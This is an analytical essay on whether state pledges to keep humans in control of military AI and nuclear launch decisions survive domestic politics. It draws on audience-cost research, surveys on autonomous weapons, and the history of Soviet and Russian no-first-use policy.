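# How durable are national pledges of restraint on military AI under domestic political pressure?

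## What a pledge of restraint is and how to tell whether it has lasted

A pledge of restraint is a state's public promise not to build, test, deploy or use a weapon, or to use it only within a stated limit. Governments made such promises about nuclear tests, germ weapons and landmines during the twentieth century, and more recently they have begun to make them about artificial intelligence (AI). Several nuclear powers have promised that a human will always decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and some governments have promised to keep human judgment over what autonomous weapons attack.

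In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Biden left office about nine weeks later. The sentence is still online, on an archived page whose banner describes the contents as historical material "frozen in time". What stops a successor from dropping such a promise, or the same leader from dropping it in a crisis, depends partly on the form of the promise.

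### From a remark to a treaty

The easiest pledge to undo is a spoken remark or a line in a summit readout, the summary a government publishes after a meeting. The leader who made the pledge can drop it the same day, and a successor can abandon it by never mentioning it. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a television interviewer that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

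A written doctrine, an official document on when and how a state would use its weapons, takes more effort to replace. The government of the day can rewrite it through a policy review, which takes months but usually doesn't require a vote in parliament. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Trump administration could have dropped that promise but repeated it in nearly the same words in May 2026, in a report for a conference on the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

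A ministry directive is an order to the ministry's own staff. The main American example on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in 2012 and the department updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The department can replace its directive, and the president can tell it to. On June 5, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the text and ordered a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Congress had no vote on this. A week later, a Democratic senator, Gallego (2026), sent the defense secretary six questions about friendly fire, civilian harm and enemy tampering and asked for answers within two weeks, but a senator's letter cannot delay a directive.

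When several states issue a joint political declaration, none of them can change the text alone, but each can abandon it at once and without notice. Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) report in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* that in Shenzhen Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin jointly reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, with no time frame. One could rank such declarations below directives, because a president's signature on a declaration changes no officer's standing orders, whereas a directive sets out for a large bureaucracy which reviews a weapon must pass before anyone fields it. One could also rank them higher, because backing out in front of rivals and allies probably does a government more political damage than revising an internal manual, though that is a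 guess about politics rather than a point of law.

A statute binds later governments until the legislature changes it. In the United States, a change needs approval by both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override a veto, and this can take years. Rules on military AI are usually passed as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe it as one of the few bills that Congress must pass every year, which makes it a convenient place to add or remove an AI rule.

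The wording of a statute matters as much as its rank. Section 1638 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2025, headed "Sense of Congress" in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. It bans no particular system and sets no penalty. The Senate Armed Services Committee's much firmer draft for fiscal 2027 would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. As of mid-October 2026, the committee had approved that text and the full House had passed a different bill, as Cooper and Burke (2026) describe in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. The draft has no legal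 force until both chambers agree on it and it becomes law.

Treaties usually contain a withdrawal clause with a notice period. A state that wants to leave the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty must give six months' notice, and if it is at war when that period ends, it stays bound until the war is over. Who may give notice depends on the country's constitution. In several European states, parliament has to vote. American presidents have withdrawn without a vote in Congress, as George W. Bush did in 2002 when he took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, six months after giving notice. A treaty can therefore be easier for an American president to escape than a statute, and the kind of pledge that is hardest to abandon differs from one country to another.

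These procedures slow down a successor who has weeks or months to act. A notice period is no obstacle to a leader who believes that enemy missiles are already in the air and has only minutes to respond. The outcome then depends on what the armed forces have already built and practised, in particular whether they own a system that can fire without a person, and the text of a pledge is a poor guide to that.

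### Three tests of whether a pledge has lasted

People often confuse three aspects of a pledge's durability. *Formal survival* means that the pledge is still official policy or law. *Compliance* means that the state's actions match the pledge, whether or not its wording has changed. *Credibility* is the degree to which other states believe the pledge and base their plans on it.

Suppose a country publishes a doctrine under which a soldier must approve every strike by its armed drones. Two years later it is fighting a border war, and the enemy jams the radio link between the drones and their operators. The defence ministry quietly installs software that lets the drones choose targets and fire when the link fails, but leaves the doctrine unchanged. The pledge has survived formally but failed on compliance. It may still be credible, because neighbouring countries cannot inspect the drones' software.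 Now suppose the ministry refuses the software and loses hundreds of drones, while a neighbour that never believed the doctrine builds its own autonomous drones in response. The state has kept its pledge but gained no restraint from the neighbour.

Formal survival is the easiest of the three to check, since it takes only the documents. Compliance is harder to check because declaratory policy (what a government says in public about how it would use a weapon) can differ from secret plans, and the difference may emerge only through inspectors, defectors or archives, sometimes decades later. A government can also weaken a safeguard without changing its text, by cutting funding for the people who carry it out. The Senate draft for fiscal 2027 would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for checking that autonomous weapons function as expected, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's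 budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

What rivals build and how they plan are better evidence of a pledge's credibility than what they say. Officials have reason to overstate their distrust, for instance when they want money for a new weapon, and diplomats have reason to understate it. A rival may also believe a pledge today and still prepare in case a new government drops it.

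### Pressures at home

A change of the party in power is the most regular domestic pressure on a pledge. New governments like to undo their predecessors' policies, and an inherited pledge has few supporters in the new cabinet. The June 2026 memorandum that reopened Directive 3000.09 also ordered a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's other limits on military AI, as Freedberg (2026) reports in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*.

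Nationalist campaigning can put pressure on a pledge before anyone takes office, because a candidate can present restraint as weakness and promise to end it. India's Bharatiya Janata Party, for example, promised in its 2014 election manifesto to revise the country's nuclear doctrine. Even if such a promise comes to nothing, it shows other states that the pledge is open to dispute at home. The opposing pressure is the political penalty a leader faces at home for going back on a public commitment, which political scientists call an audience cost.

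Military and industrial interests press more steadily. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in early October 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for organising it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Such a command would have officers, a budget and a mission that all depend on autonomous weapons, so it would very likely lobby for looser limits on them. Companies do not always push in the same direction. Early in 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, and Liang describes the Pentagon's response as unprecedented coercion.

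A rival's breach gives opponents of a pledge their best argument, because voters can see why their country should not be the only one to keep its word. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating it. A war or crisis has a similar effect even without a breach, because a weapon that a government could do without in peacetime may seem indispensable once soldiers are dying for lack of it.

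Domestic politics can also strengthen a pledge. Alarm at the Trump administration's revisions helped produce the Senate committee's provisions on autonomous weapons. The provisions began largely as a Democratic bill, and the Republican majority accepted them into its draft. The same draft urges the Pentagon to make the most of autonomous weapons and would create a command for robotic systems, so the senators who wanted legal limits did not oppose the weapons themselves.

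### Command and control, autonomy and the loop

*Nuclear command and control* consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and order a launch. In the United States, roughly, satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch and radars then track the missile. Officers judge whether the attack is real and brief the president, who chooses among prepared options. The order goes out in code, and crews check that it is genuine before carrying it out. Only one of these steps is the decision to launch, but AI could enter at almost any of them, from reading the satellite data to drafting the options.

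An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human action once someone has activated it. *Decision support* is software that gathers or filters information, or makes recommendations, for a human who formally decides. A program that ranks a thousand buildings as possible targets and leaves an officer to approve each strike is decision support, even if the officer approves them all and spends only a few seconds on each. CSIS argues that the software running the whole sequence from finding a target to striking it should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. If governments adopted that view, rules written for autonomous weapons would apply to much of what they now class as decision support.

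Diplomats and soldiers describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop", the cycle of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person has selected and authorised it, as when a drone pilot picks out a vehicle and fires a missile at it. A human *on the loop* supervises and can stop an attack, but the system does not wait for approval. Some ship-mounted guns work this way against incoming missiles, which arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. With humans *out of the loop*, nobody supervises the attack. A common example is Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area and dives at any enemy radar it detects.

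The Pentagon uses roughly similar categories. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, matches "in the loop" with what the department calls semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service reports that states have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Two governments can therefore make the same promise and mean different things by it.

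Small differences in wording can therefore matter a great deal. Directive 3000.09, in the Department of Defense's summary of the 2023 version, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That phrase does not require a human in the loop, and it lets the department decide what is appropriate. On nuclear weapons, Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use them. A joint paper that the United States, Britain and France submitted in 2022 also covered actions critical to "informing" that decision, as the Arms Control Association notes. If a president ordered a launch relying only on a machine's assessment that an attack was under way, this would arguably break the broader promise in the joint paper but not the one Biden and Xi made.

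### How far past cases can guide

The record of earlier pledges is short and mostly nuclear. It includes the no-first-use promises of the Soviet Union, China and India, and halts in nuclear testing, along with the renunciation of biological weapons and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. These cases can show how a pledge fails, who brings it down and in what order things happen. But because they were chosen for their resemblance to the AI pledges in one respect or another, and not at random, they can't be used to estimate how often pledges fail. The documentation is also uneven, since broken promises tend to attract more investigators and historians than quietly kept ones.

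Nuclear weapons are also an awkward comparison for military software. Few states own them, heads of government control them closely, and seismometers can detect a test explosion from thousands of kilometres away. A software update that removes the human from a drone's firing sequence leaves neighbouring states almost nothing to detect. Landmines may be a closer comparison for autonomous weapons, because they are cheap, ordinary soldiers want them, and they also go off without anyone deciding at that moment whom to kill.

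## Do voters punish leaders who break a pledge?

Political scientists who think a public promise can bind a government usually cite domestic audience costs. The idea comes from the study of threats. James Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled a crisis in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

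Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, describe two effects of the penalty in this model, which they then criticise. A leader who publicly risks the penalty shows the rival a strong will to fight. The penalty can also commit a leader to fighting who at first did not care enough to do so, because backing down has become worse than fighting. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, since their leaders answer to voters.

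Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) later distinguished two ways of making a commitment believable. Leaders *tie their hands* when they expose themselves to a penalty they suffer only if they fail to follow through. They *sink costs* when they spend money up front, for instance by mobilising troops. The nearest equivalent for a pledge of restraint would be scrapping a fleet of armed drones, though this would also make the pledge harder to break, because the government would have to buy the fleet again first. Biden and Xi spent nothing up front on their sentence in Lima, so any restraint it imposes must come from a penalty for breaking it.

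### A worked example

Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, compares the domestic cost of backing down from a threat with the cost of going to war. One can write a similar inequality for a pledge of restraint. Let *G* be what a leader gains by breaking the pledge, *D* the penalty at home and *F* the penalty abroad, where rivals may arm in response and allies may withdraw cooperation. The pledge holds when

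*G* < *D* + *F*

Suppose a government has promised not to field drones that fire without human approval, and points measure whatever its leader cares about. Fielding the drones would gain the leader 10 points, but breaking the promise would lose the leader 7 points abroad. The voters who matter to the leader could add or subtract 10 points if they all took the same side. Of these voters, 80 percent dislike the drones and 20 percent want them, so *D*, the net penalty at home, is 8 minus 2, or 6. The total penalty is 13, which exceeds the 10 points gained, so the pledge holds.

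Suppose nationalist politicians then persuade the country that restraint is weakness, and 70 percent of those voters come to want the drones. *D* becomes 3 minus 7, or −4, which means the domestic penalty has turned into a reward. With the foreign penalty at 7, the total penalty is only 3, against a gain of 10. The pledge would hold only if the foreign penalty rose above 14.

| Situation | Gain | Penalty at home | Penalty abroad | Result |
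|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 10 | 6 | 7 | Holds (10 < 13) |
| War makes the drones more valuable | 15 | 6 | 7 | Breaks (15 > 13) |
| Most key voters want the drones | 10 | −4 | 7 | Breaks (10 > 3) |
| Secret breach, even chance of discovery | 10 | 3 | 3.5 | Breaks (10 > 6.5) |

The last row matters for software, which outsiders can rarely inspect. With these numbers, a government tempted to cheat in secret keeps its word only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above 10 in 13, or about 77 percent.

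Fearon's theory concerns threats. A leader who fails to carry out a threat looks weak and inconsistent, while one who breaks a promise of restraint looks inconsistent but may also look strong. *D* also depends on whose votes the leader needs, so the same breach can ruin one politician and help another in the same country.

### Broken threats and broken promises

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) provided the first direct evidence. American respondents read about a country that invades its neighbour. In one version the president stays out, and in another the president threatens to intervene and then doesn't. Approval was 16 points lower after the empty threat, and the drop was larger when the president had escalated further.

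In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) added the case that matters for pledges of restraint, a president who promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in 2014. Some participants who read about a reversal also read that the president had received new information and that military experts supported the change.

| The president said | The president then | Approval | Approval with new information |
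|---|---|---|---|
| "We will intervene" | sent troops | 53% | not tested |
| "We will intervene" | stayed out | 29% | 65% |
| "We will stay out" | stayed out | 51% | not tested |
| "We will stay out" | sent troops | 41% | 51% |

Levy and colleagues compare presidents who went back on their word with presidents who took the same action without having said they would do otherwise. Approval is 22 points lower after an empty threat and 12 points lower after a broken promise to stay out of a conflict. But a leader who has already promised to stay out must choose between keeping the promise, which gets 51 percent approval, and breaking it, which gets 41 percent. Breaking it while citing new information also gets 51 percent, so the penalty disappears. A government that wants to drop a pledge on autonomous weapons will nearly always have new information to cite, such as an intelligence report on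 a rival's drones.

Two things may explain why voters go easier on a broken promise than on a broken threat. Respondents were more likely to assume, without being told, that a president who went to war after promising not to had learned something new. They may also have taken "we will stay out" to mean "for now", whereas a threat states what will trigger it. If so, voters should punish a leader more for breaking a pledge with precise conditions than for breaking a vague one, though Levy and colleagues left that test for later. Their sample was also young, with 86 percent under 44, and staying out of someone else's war is only roughly comparable to giving up a weapon.

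The new-information test comes from Levendusky and Horowitz (2012), who found 39 percent approval for a president who backed down from a threat after citing new information and 33 percent for one who had never made a threat. The difference was not statistically significant, so the safer reading is that citing new information cancels the penalty for backing down but does not necessarily make a president more popular than one who never made a threat.

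Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that experiments like Tomz's combine two reactions. Some people punish a leader for inconsistency, while others object to the threat of force itself, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. Their experiment separated the two, and they concluded that earlier work had probably overstated how much people care about inconsistency. The balance between the two reactions also varied with the leader's constituency. If a leader breaks a pledge of restraint, dovish voters could punish both the inconsistency and the belligerence, but a mostly hawkish base may punish only the inconsistency.

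*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012, a draft of an article published in 2014) also examines whether people care about the promise or the policy, using an experiment on trade agreements. Respondents who strongly favored or opposed protection reacted much less to news that a policy would break an agreement than those without strong views on trade. If military AI works the same way, a leader who breaks a pledge will lose the most support among people who had not thought much about the subject. That group could be large in a quiet year but shrink after months of nationalist campaigning.

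There is also some doubt about why people punish inconsistency. Fearon argues that voters want to protect their country's reputation. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (Duck of Minerva, 2019) reports a placebo test in which Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who made empty threats, even though those threats did not put America's reputation at risk. Party loyalty may matter less than expected. The experiment in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, run between the 2016 election and the inauguration, found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for empty threats. That is weak evidence about promises of restraint, because the two parties' voters may disagree about the policy itself.

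### Why hawks find arms control easier

If domestic opinion favours whoever looks strong, a leader with a tough reputation should also find it easier to promise restraint. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, make this argument about arms control treaties. A dovish president is likely to favour almost any treaty, so a sceptical voter learns little from their support about whether this one is safe. A hawk's support is more informative. The dove therefore has to win over hawks in the legislature with extra concessions, usually military spending, and these are the premium in the title.

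Barack Obama's experience in 2010 fits the argument. To get the New START treaty through the Senate, the administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, and the treaty passed by 71 votes to 26. Ronald Reagan's treaty on intermediate-range missiles had passed by 93 to 5. (Richard Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons in 1969 is another case of a hawk who gave up a weapon.)

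By this logic, the Trump administration's decision in May 2026 to repeat Biden's promise of a human in the nuclear loop strengthened that promise at home more than another Democratic endorsement would have. It also made it harder for Republicans to attack the promise as a Democratic weakness. But a hawk's supporters are the most likely to applaud if the hawk later changes course, so a hawk may find it politically easy both to make a pledge and to break it.

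### Would voters object to the weapon itself?

If voters care more about policy than about consistency, their response to a broken pledge depends largely on whether they object to the weapon's use. American results on nuclear weapons are not reassuring. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) showed Americans a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. When a nuclear and a conventional strike were equally likely to destroy the laboratory, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did.

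In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) described to survey respondents a war in which 20,000 American soldiers would die invading Iran. More than half preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and nearly half still did when the strike would kill two million. With Janina Dill, they later found substantial support for nuclear use in Britain, France and Israel too.

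Critics objected to the design of these surveys. The political scientist Charli Carpenter complained in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that the 2013 study had not measured how the number of civilians harmed affected people's answers. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery returned to the Iran survey with questions about law and ethics, and concluded that Americans care more about protecting civilians than the original results suggested. So people's answers depend partly on what they were thinking about just before the question, and in a real crisis a president would have a good deal of influence over what they were thinking about.

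Research on autonomous weapons started with much the same dispute. Michael Horowitz reported in 2016 that American opposition weakened when respondents read that the weapons would protect American troops or that other countries had them. Carpenter replied that such prompts push people to calculate advantage, and so measure when they will set moral concerns aside. Horowitz defended the study in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). The study may well be a flawed measure of conscience, but its prompts are the same arguments a government would make if it wanted to abandon a pledge.

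Later experiments also found that opposition was conditional. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they believed autonomous weapons made more mistakes than systems under human control, so better software could erode the opposition. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that attitudes are more stable where they rest on moral conviction. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) points out that most experiments used American respondents and often "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

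The broadest recent evidence is a survey that did not test how people react to a broken pledge. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, such as picking targets for air strikes. In every country, respondents were least favourable to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in Britain, at 3.89.

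Hawkish respondents were more favourable to military AI, and so, unexpectedly, were respondents who saw AI as risky. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people who see AI as risky expect other states to build these weapons and conclude that their own country needs them too. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, but if it is right, public alarm about AI does not automatically help pledges of restraint. Moral objection to lethal autonomy had almost no relation to overall support for the six uses, and clearly lowered support only for the fully autonomous weapon.

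The worked example's *D* is probably positive when a government removes the human from a decision to kill, and close to zero when it adds decision support. Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), a poll of 1,976 American adults for a technology think tank, describes the demand for human control as bipartisan, so neither party's leaders could count on their own voters to welcome full autonomy.

Giving a machine the ability to launch nuclear weapons would be a more extreme step, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* predicts public outcry at any such proposal. The article also argues that Biden and Xi could agree so easily because no leader wants to hand over that decision. If so, leaders gain very little from breaking the pledge (*G* is tiny), and even a very small penalty would be enough to sustain it.

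In an experiment with British members of parliament and members of the public, a nuclear threat was more believable when a computer, rather than a person, would carry it out, according to its designers' summary in War on the Rocks. Automating a launch makes it very hard for a leader to back down. Under Fearon's theory, leaders making threats should limit their options in this way. A government trying to deter a rival from intervening in a war therefore has something to gain from breaking a promise of human control, and it would have to do so publicly for the threat to work. Few leaders seem likely to accept that loss of control, however.

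### The historical objection

In all these experiments, people react to a few sentences about an imaginary crisis. Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the Iran hostage crisis, and found hardly any. Leaders seldom made threats clear enough to commit them to act. Publics cared more about the outcome than about consistency, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The few audience costs they found came from publics that had wanted a hard line before any threat was made. *Audience Costs: An Historical Analysis* (Trachtenberg, 2012) examined about a dozen great-power crises and reached a similar conclusion.

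The usual reply is that the cases in which audience costs matter most never become crises for historians to study, because leaders who expect a heavy penalty don't bluff, and rivals who see that a leader can't back down give way early. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, 2018) tries to address this problem by estimating each country's audience costs from real disputes, using a model in which governments look ahead.

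The critics also doubt that rivals notice these costs. Khrushchev apparently gave little thought to John F. Kennedy's domestic position during the Cuban crisis. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, tested this on 1,404 Americans, who read about a foreign leader threatening an American base. Respondents thought the leader's approval at home would be 28.6 points lower after an empty threat than after no threat. Ordinary people can evidently see a foreign leader's audience cost when a researcher lays out the facts, but Khrushchev had many other things to consider during the crisis.

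The selection argument is sound within its limits, but it does not rebut the point about vagueness. Snyder and Borghard describe how leaders who back down from a threat escape blame by claiming, for example, that the threat did not cover what the rival did. Leaders can escape blame for breaking pledges of restraint in similar ways. A defence secretary who approves a weapon that chooses its own targets can say that it still allows "appropriate levels of human judgment", and few voters will know enough to disagree. If voters mostly punish policies they already dislike, a pledge on military AI is also only as strong as existing opposition to the weapon.

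### Audience costs in China and Russia

China and Russia, two of the governments whose AI pledges matter most, do not face competitive elections. Takei and colleagues varied whether the foreign leader ran a democracy or a dictatorship, and found no significant difference in the penalty Americans expected the leader to face. They also cite Weeks (2008), who argued that most kinds of autocracy can generate audience costs as large as a democracy's. The audience in these autocracies is the insiders who can remove the leader, as Khrushchev's colleagues did in 1964. Weeks made an exception for rulers who personally control the security services and senior appointments, because insiders cannot safely unite against them. Putin is probably such a ruler, and Xi has moved towards becoming one.

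Smetana (2025), in *Microfoundations of domestic audience costs in nondemocratic regimes*, found in a survey experiment that ordinary Russians disapprove of empty threats. But the effect was much stronger among opponents of the leadership than among its supporters, so the people most inclined to punish Putin are those whose support he needs least. Troitskiy (2026), in *Offsetting Audience Costs*, describes how the Kremlin has bargained with insiders during the war in Ukraine over who is held responsible for risky decisions, which partly protects it if the war goes badly.

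However, propaganda has not simply turned the penalty into a reward. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* summarises an experiment by Smetana and Michal Onderco on a representative Russian sample, which found that views on using nuclear weapons against NATO stayed stable after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Arms Control Association's *What the Russian Public Thinks About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* also reports that enthusiasm for nuclear use in Ukraine has not grown, despite extensive official messaging.

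*Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments in China on territorial disputes. Citizens disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that are not carried out. The Chinese government can therefore satisfy some nationalist feeling with aggressive words alone, which may make a pledge of restraint easier to keep.

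Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, describes how the Chinese government can signal resolve or restraint through its handling of protests against foreign countries. These protests are risky for the government because crowds can turn against it and are hard to disperse. Allowing them shows resolve, because concessions would then anger people already in the streets. When the government suppresses them, it gives up some support at home to keep room for compromise, which can reassure a foreign government. This signaling has worked in disputes that draw protesters, such as those with Japan over islands and wartime history. Chinese crowds have not protested over who controls a missile launch or a drone, so the government has no protests to suppress as a signal of restraint on military AI.

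## No first use in the Soviet Union, Russia and China

A no-first-use pledge is a promise never to use nuclear weapons unless an enemy uses them first. China made one in 1964 and the Soviet Union in 1982, and neither government had to answer to voters for keeping it. Russia dropped the Soviet pledge less than two years after the Soviet Union collapsed. China has kept its pledge, and it and India are now the only nuclear powers with such a policy. But China's nuclear forces have changed so much that many foreign analysts doubt the pledge still matches them.

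### Brezhnev's promise

On June 15, 1982, Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko read a message from the country's leader, Leonid Brezhnev, at a United Nations session on disarmament. The message, published as *Message from L.I. Brezhnev* (1982), committed the Soviet Union, with immediate effect, not to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Soviet officials had said this before but had never vowed it publicly in an international forum, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *They won't initiate N-use, Soviets vow at UN parley*. Brezhnev left room to change the policy, adding that it would "continue to take into account how the other nuclear Powers act". No treaty or inspection backed the promise, and a later general secretary could have withdrawn it in another speech.

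The Soviet Union gave up little when Brezhnev pledged no first use in 1982. NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons first because it feared losing a conventional war in Europe, whereas Soviet generals thought they could win one. For *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed Andrian Danilevich, a general who had helped write the Soviet Union's secret strategy manual. He said that by 1981 the General Staff had concluded that nuclear use would be catastrophic and would hinder its own operations, and that it had begun to expect that a whole war might stay conventional. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) note in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* that other officers dated the no-first-use policy to the mid-1970s. If those officers were right, the generals no longer wanted the option of first use by the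 time Brezhnev renounced it.

### What the war plans show

After German unification in 1990, researchers gained access to the files of the East German army, which would have fought beside Soviet troops in the Warsaw Pact. *By Blood, Not Ballots* (Boll, 1994) describes a plan for an offensive through West Germany to the Atlantic. Between 78 and 90 tactical nuclear warheads were available to support the East German troops. The planners intended to use some of them before NATO used any nuclear weapons, and had picked targets deep behind NATO's lines.

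The exercises continued after the pledge. In 1989, a staff exercise simulated 76 nuclear strikes on Schleswig-Holstein, West Germany's northernmost state. In June 1990, after the Berlin Wall had opened and East Germany had freely elected a government, Soviet and East German forces rehearsed another nuclear attack on NATO. By then, the Warsaw Pact had adopted a supposedly defensive doctrine that repeated the promise never to use nuclear weapons first, according to a Wilson Center (1987) archive record.

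This is weaker evidence of bad faith than it appears, because an exercise with nuclear strikes does not show which side fired first in the scenario. The CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986) notes that Pact exercises increasingly had NATO starting the nuclear exchange, partly for propaganda. The National Security Archive's *Soviets Planned Nuclear First Strike to Preempt West, Documents Show* (2005) bases its headline finding on documents from 1977 and 1978, several years before the pledge. Boll also found no record of how Soviet leaders would have authorised a nuclear strike.

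Much of the dispute is about pre-emption, which means hitting an enemy who is about to launch missiles. Soviet planners regarded this as a response to NATO's actions, but it would have broken the plain wording of Brezhnev's promise, since the Soviet Union would have fired first. Witnesses told Hines and colleagues that Brezhnev renounced pre-emption in 1980, but six years later the CIA still saw "a strong bias for preemption" in Soviet doctrine. It expected the temptation to pre-empt to grow as Pact troops approached the Rhine, because Soviet commanders thought NATO would almost certainly use nuclear weapons there and doubted that they could detect the preparations in time.

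The officers' testimony is open to doubt, because men who had planned a war with NATO had every reason to describe their plans as defensive. Some of it does support the pledge. They said, for instance, that standing procedure was to blow up nuclear weapons that NATO troops were about to capture rather than fire them. No war ever tested the pledge, but the evidence does show that it won little trust. Burr and Savranskaya report that the interviewers' study found American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness, so the promise may have been sincere and still failed to reassure. The Soviet Union kept thousands of tactical warheads near the front, and American officers could not have told from the warheads alone whether they were meant for a first strike or for retaliation.

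### Russia withdraws the promise

On November 2, 1993, Russia's Security Council approved a new military doctrine that dropped the Soviet pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and President Boris Yeltsin adopted it by decree. No parliament was sitting to object, because Yeltsin had dissolved it in September, and on October 4 the army had shelled its building to end an armed revolt. The army gained influence from that crisis, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia Drops No-First-Use Pledge on Its Nuclear Weapons* attributes the doctrine partly to this. Defence Minister Pavel Grachev told reporters that the Soviet Union had made the pledge and that Russia was a different state.

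The doctrine left out the old promise, as Sokov explains in *Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine*, but did not announce a right to strike first. It made a narrower promise that Russia would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries that had joined the nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, unless they attacked Russia as allies or partners of a nuclear power (Russian Federation, 1993). Russian observers thought this was meant to press Ukraine, which still had Soviet warheads on its territory, to give them up and join the treaty.

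The underlying reason was that Russia's conventional forces had shrunk and decayed, and nuclear weapons were the cheapest substitute. The Carnegie Moscow Center points out that Russia's first-use wording mirrors NATO's position during the Cold War, when NATO was the weaker side. *New Hot Air After Old?*, a Los Angeles Times editorial from that month, called Brezhnev's promise hot air to begin with. If most foreign governments agreed, Russia had little to lose abroad by dropping a promise they did not rely on.

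Russia did make the promise again when another country made it in return. In 1994 Yeltsin and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, agreed that neither country would use nuclear weapons first against the other, and the two governments wrote this into a friendship treaty in 2001.

Since 1993, Russian officials have argued mostly about how severe a conventional attack must be before Russia may respond with nuclear weapons. Russia has both raised and lowered its official threshold.

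| Year | Conventional attack that could justify nuclear use |
|---|---|
| 1982 | None |
| 1993 | A global war that puts Russia's survival at risk |
| 2000 | Large-scale aggression in situations critical to national security |
| 2010 | An attack that threatens the state's very existence |
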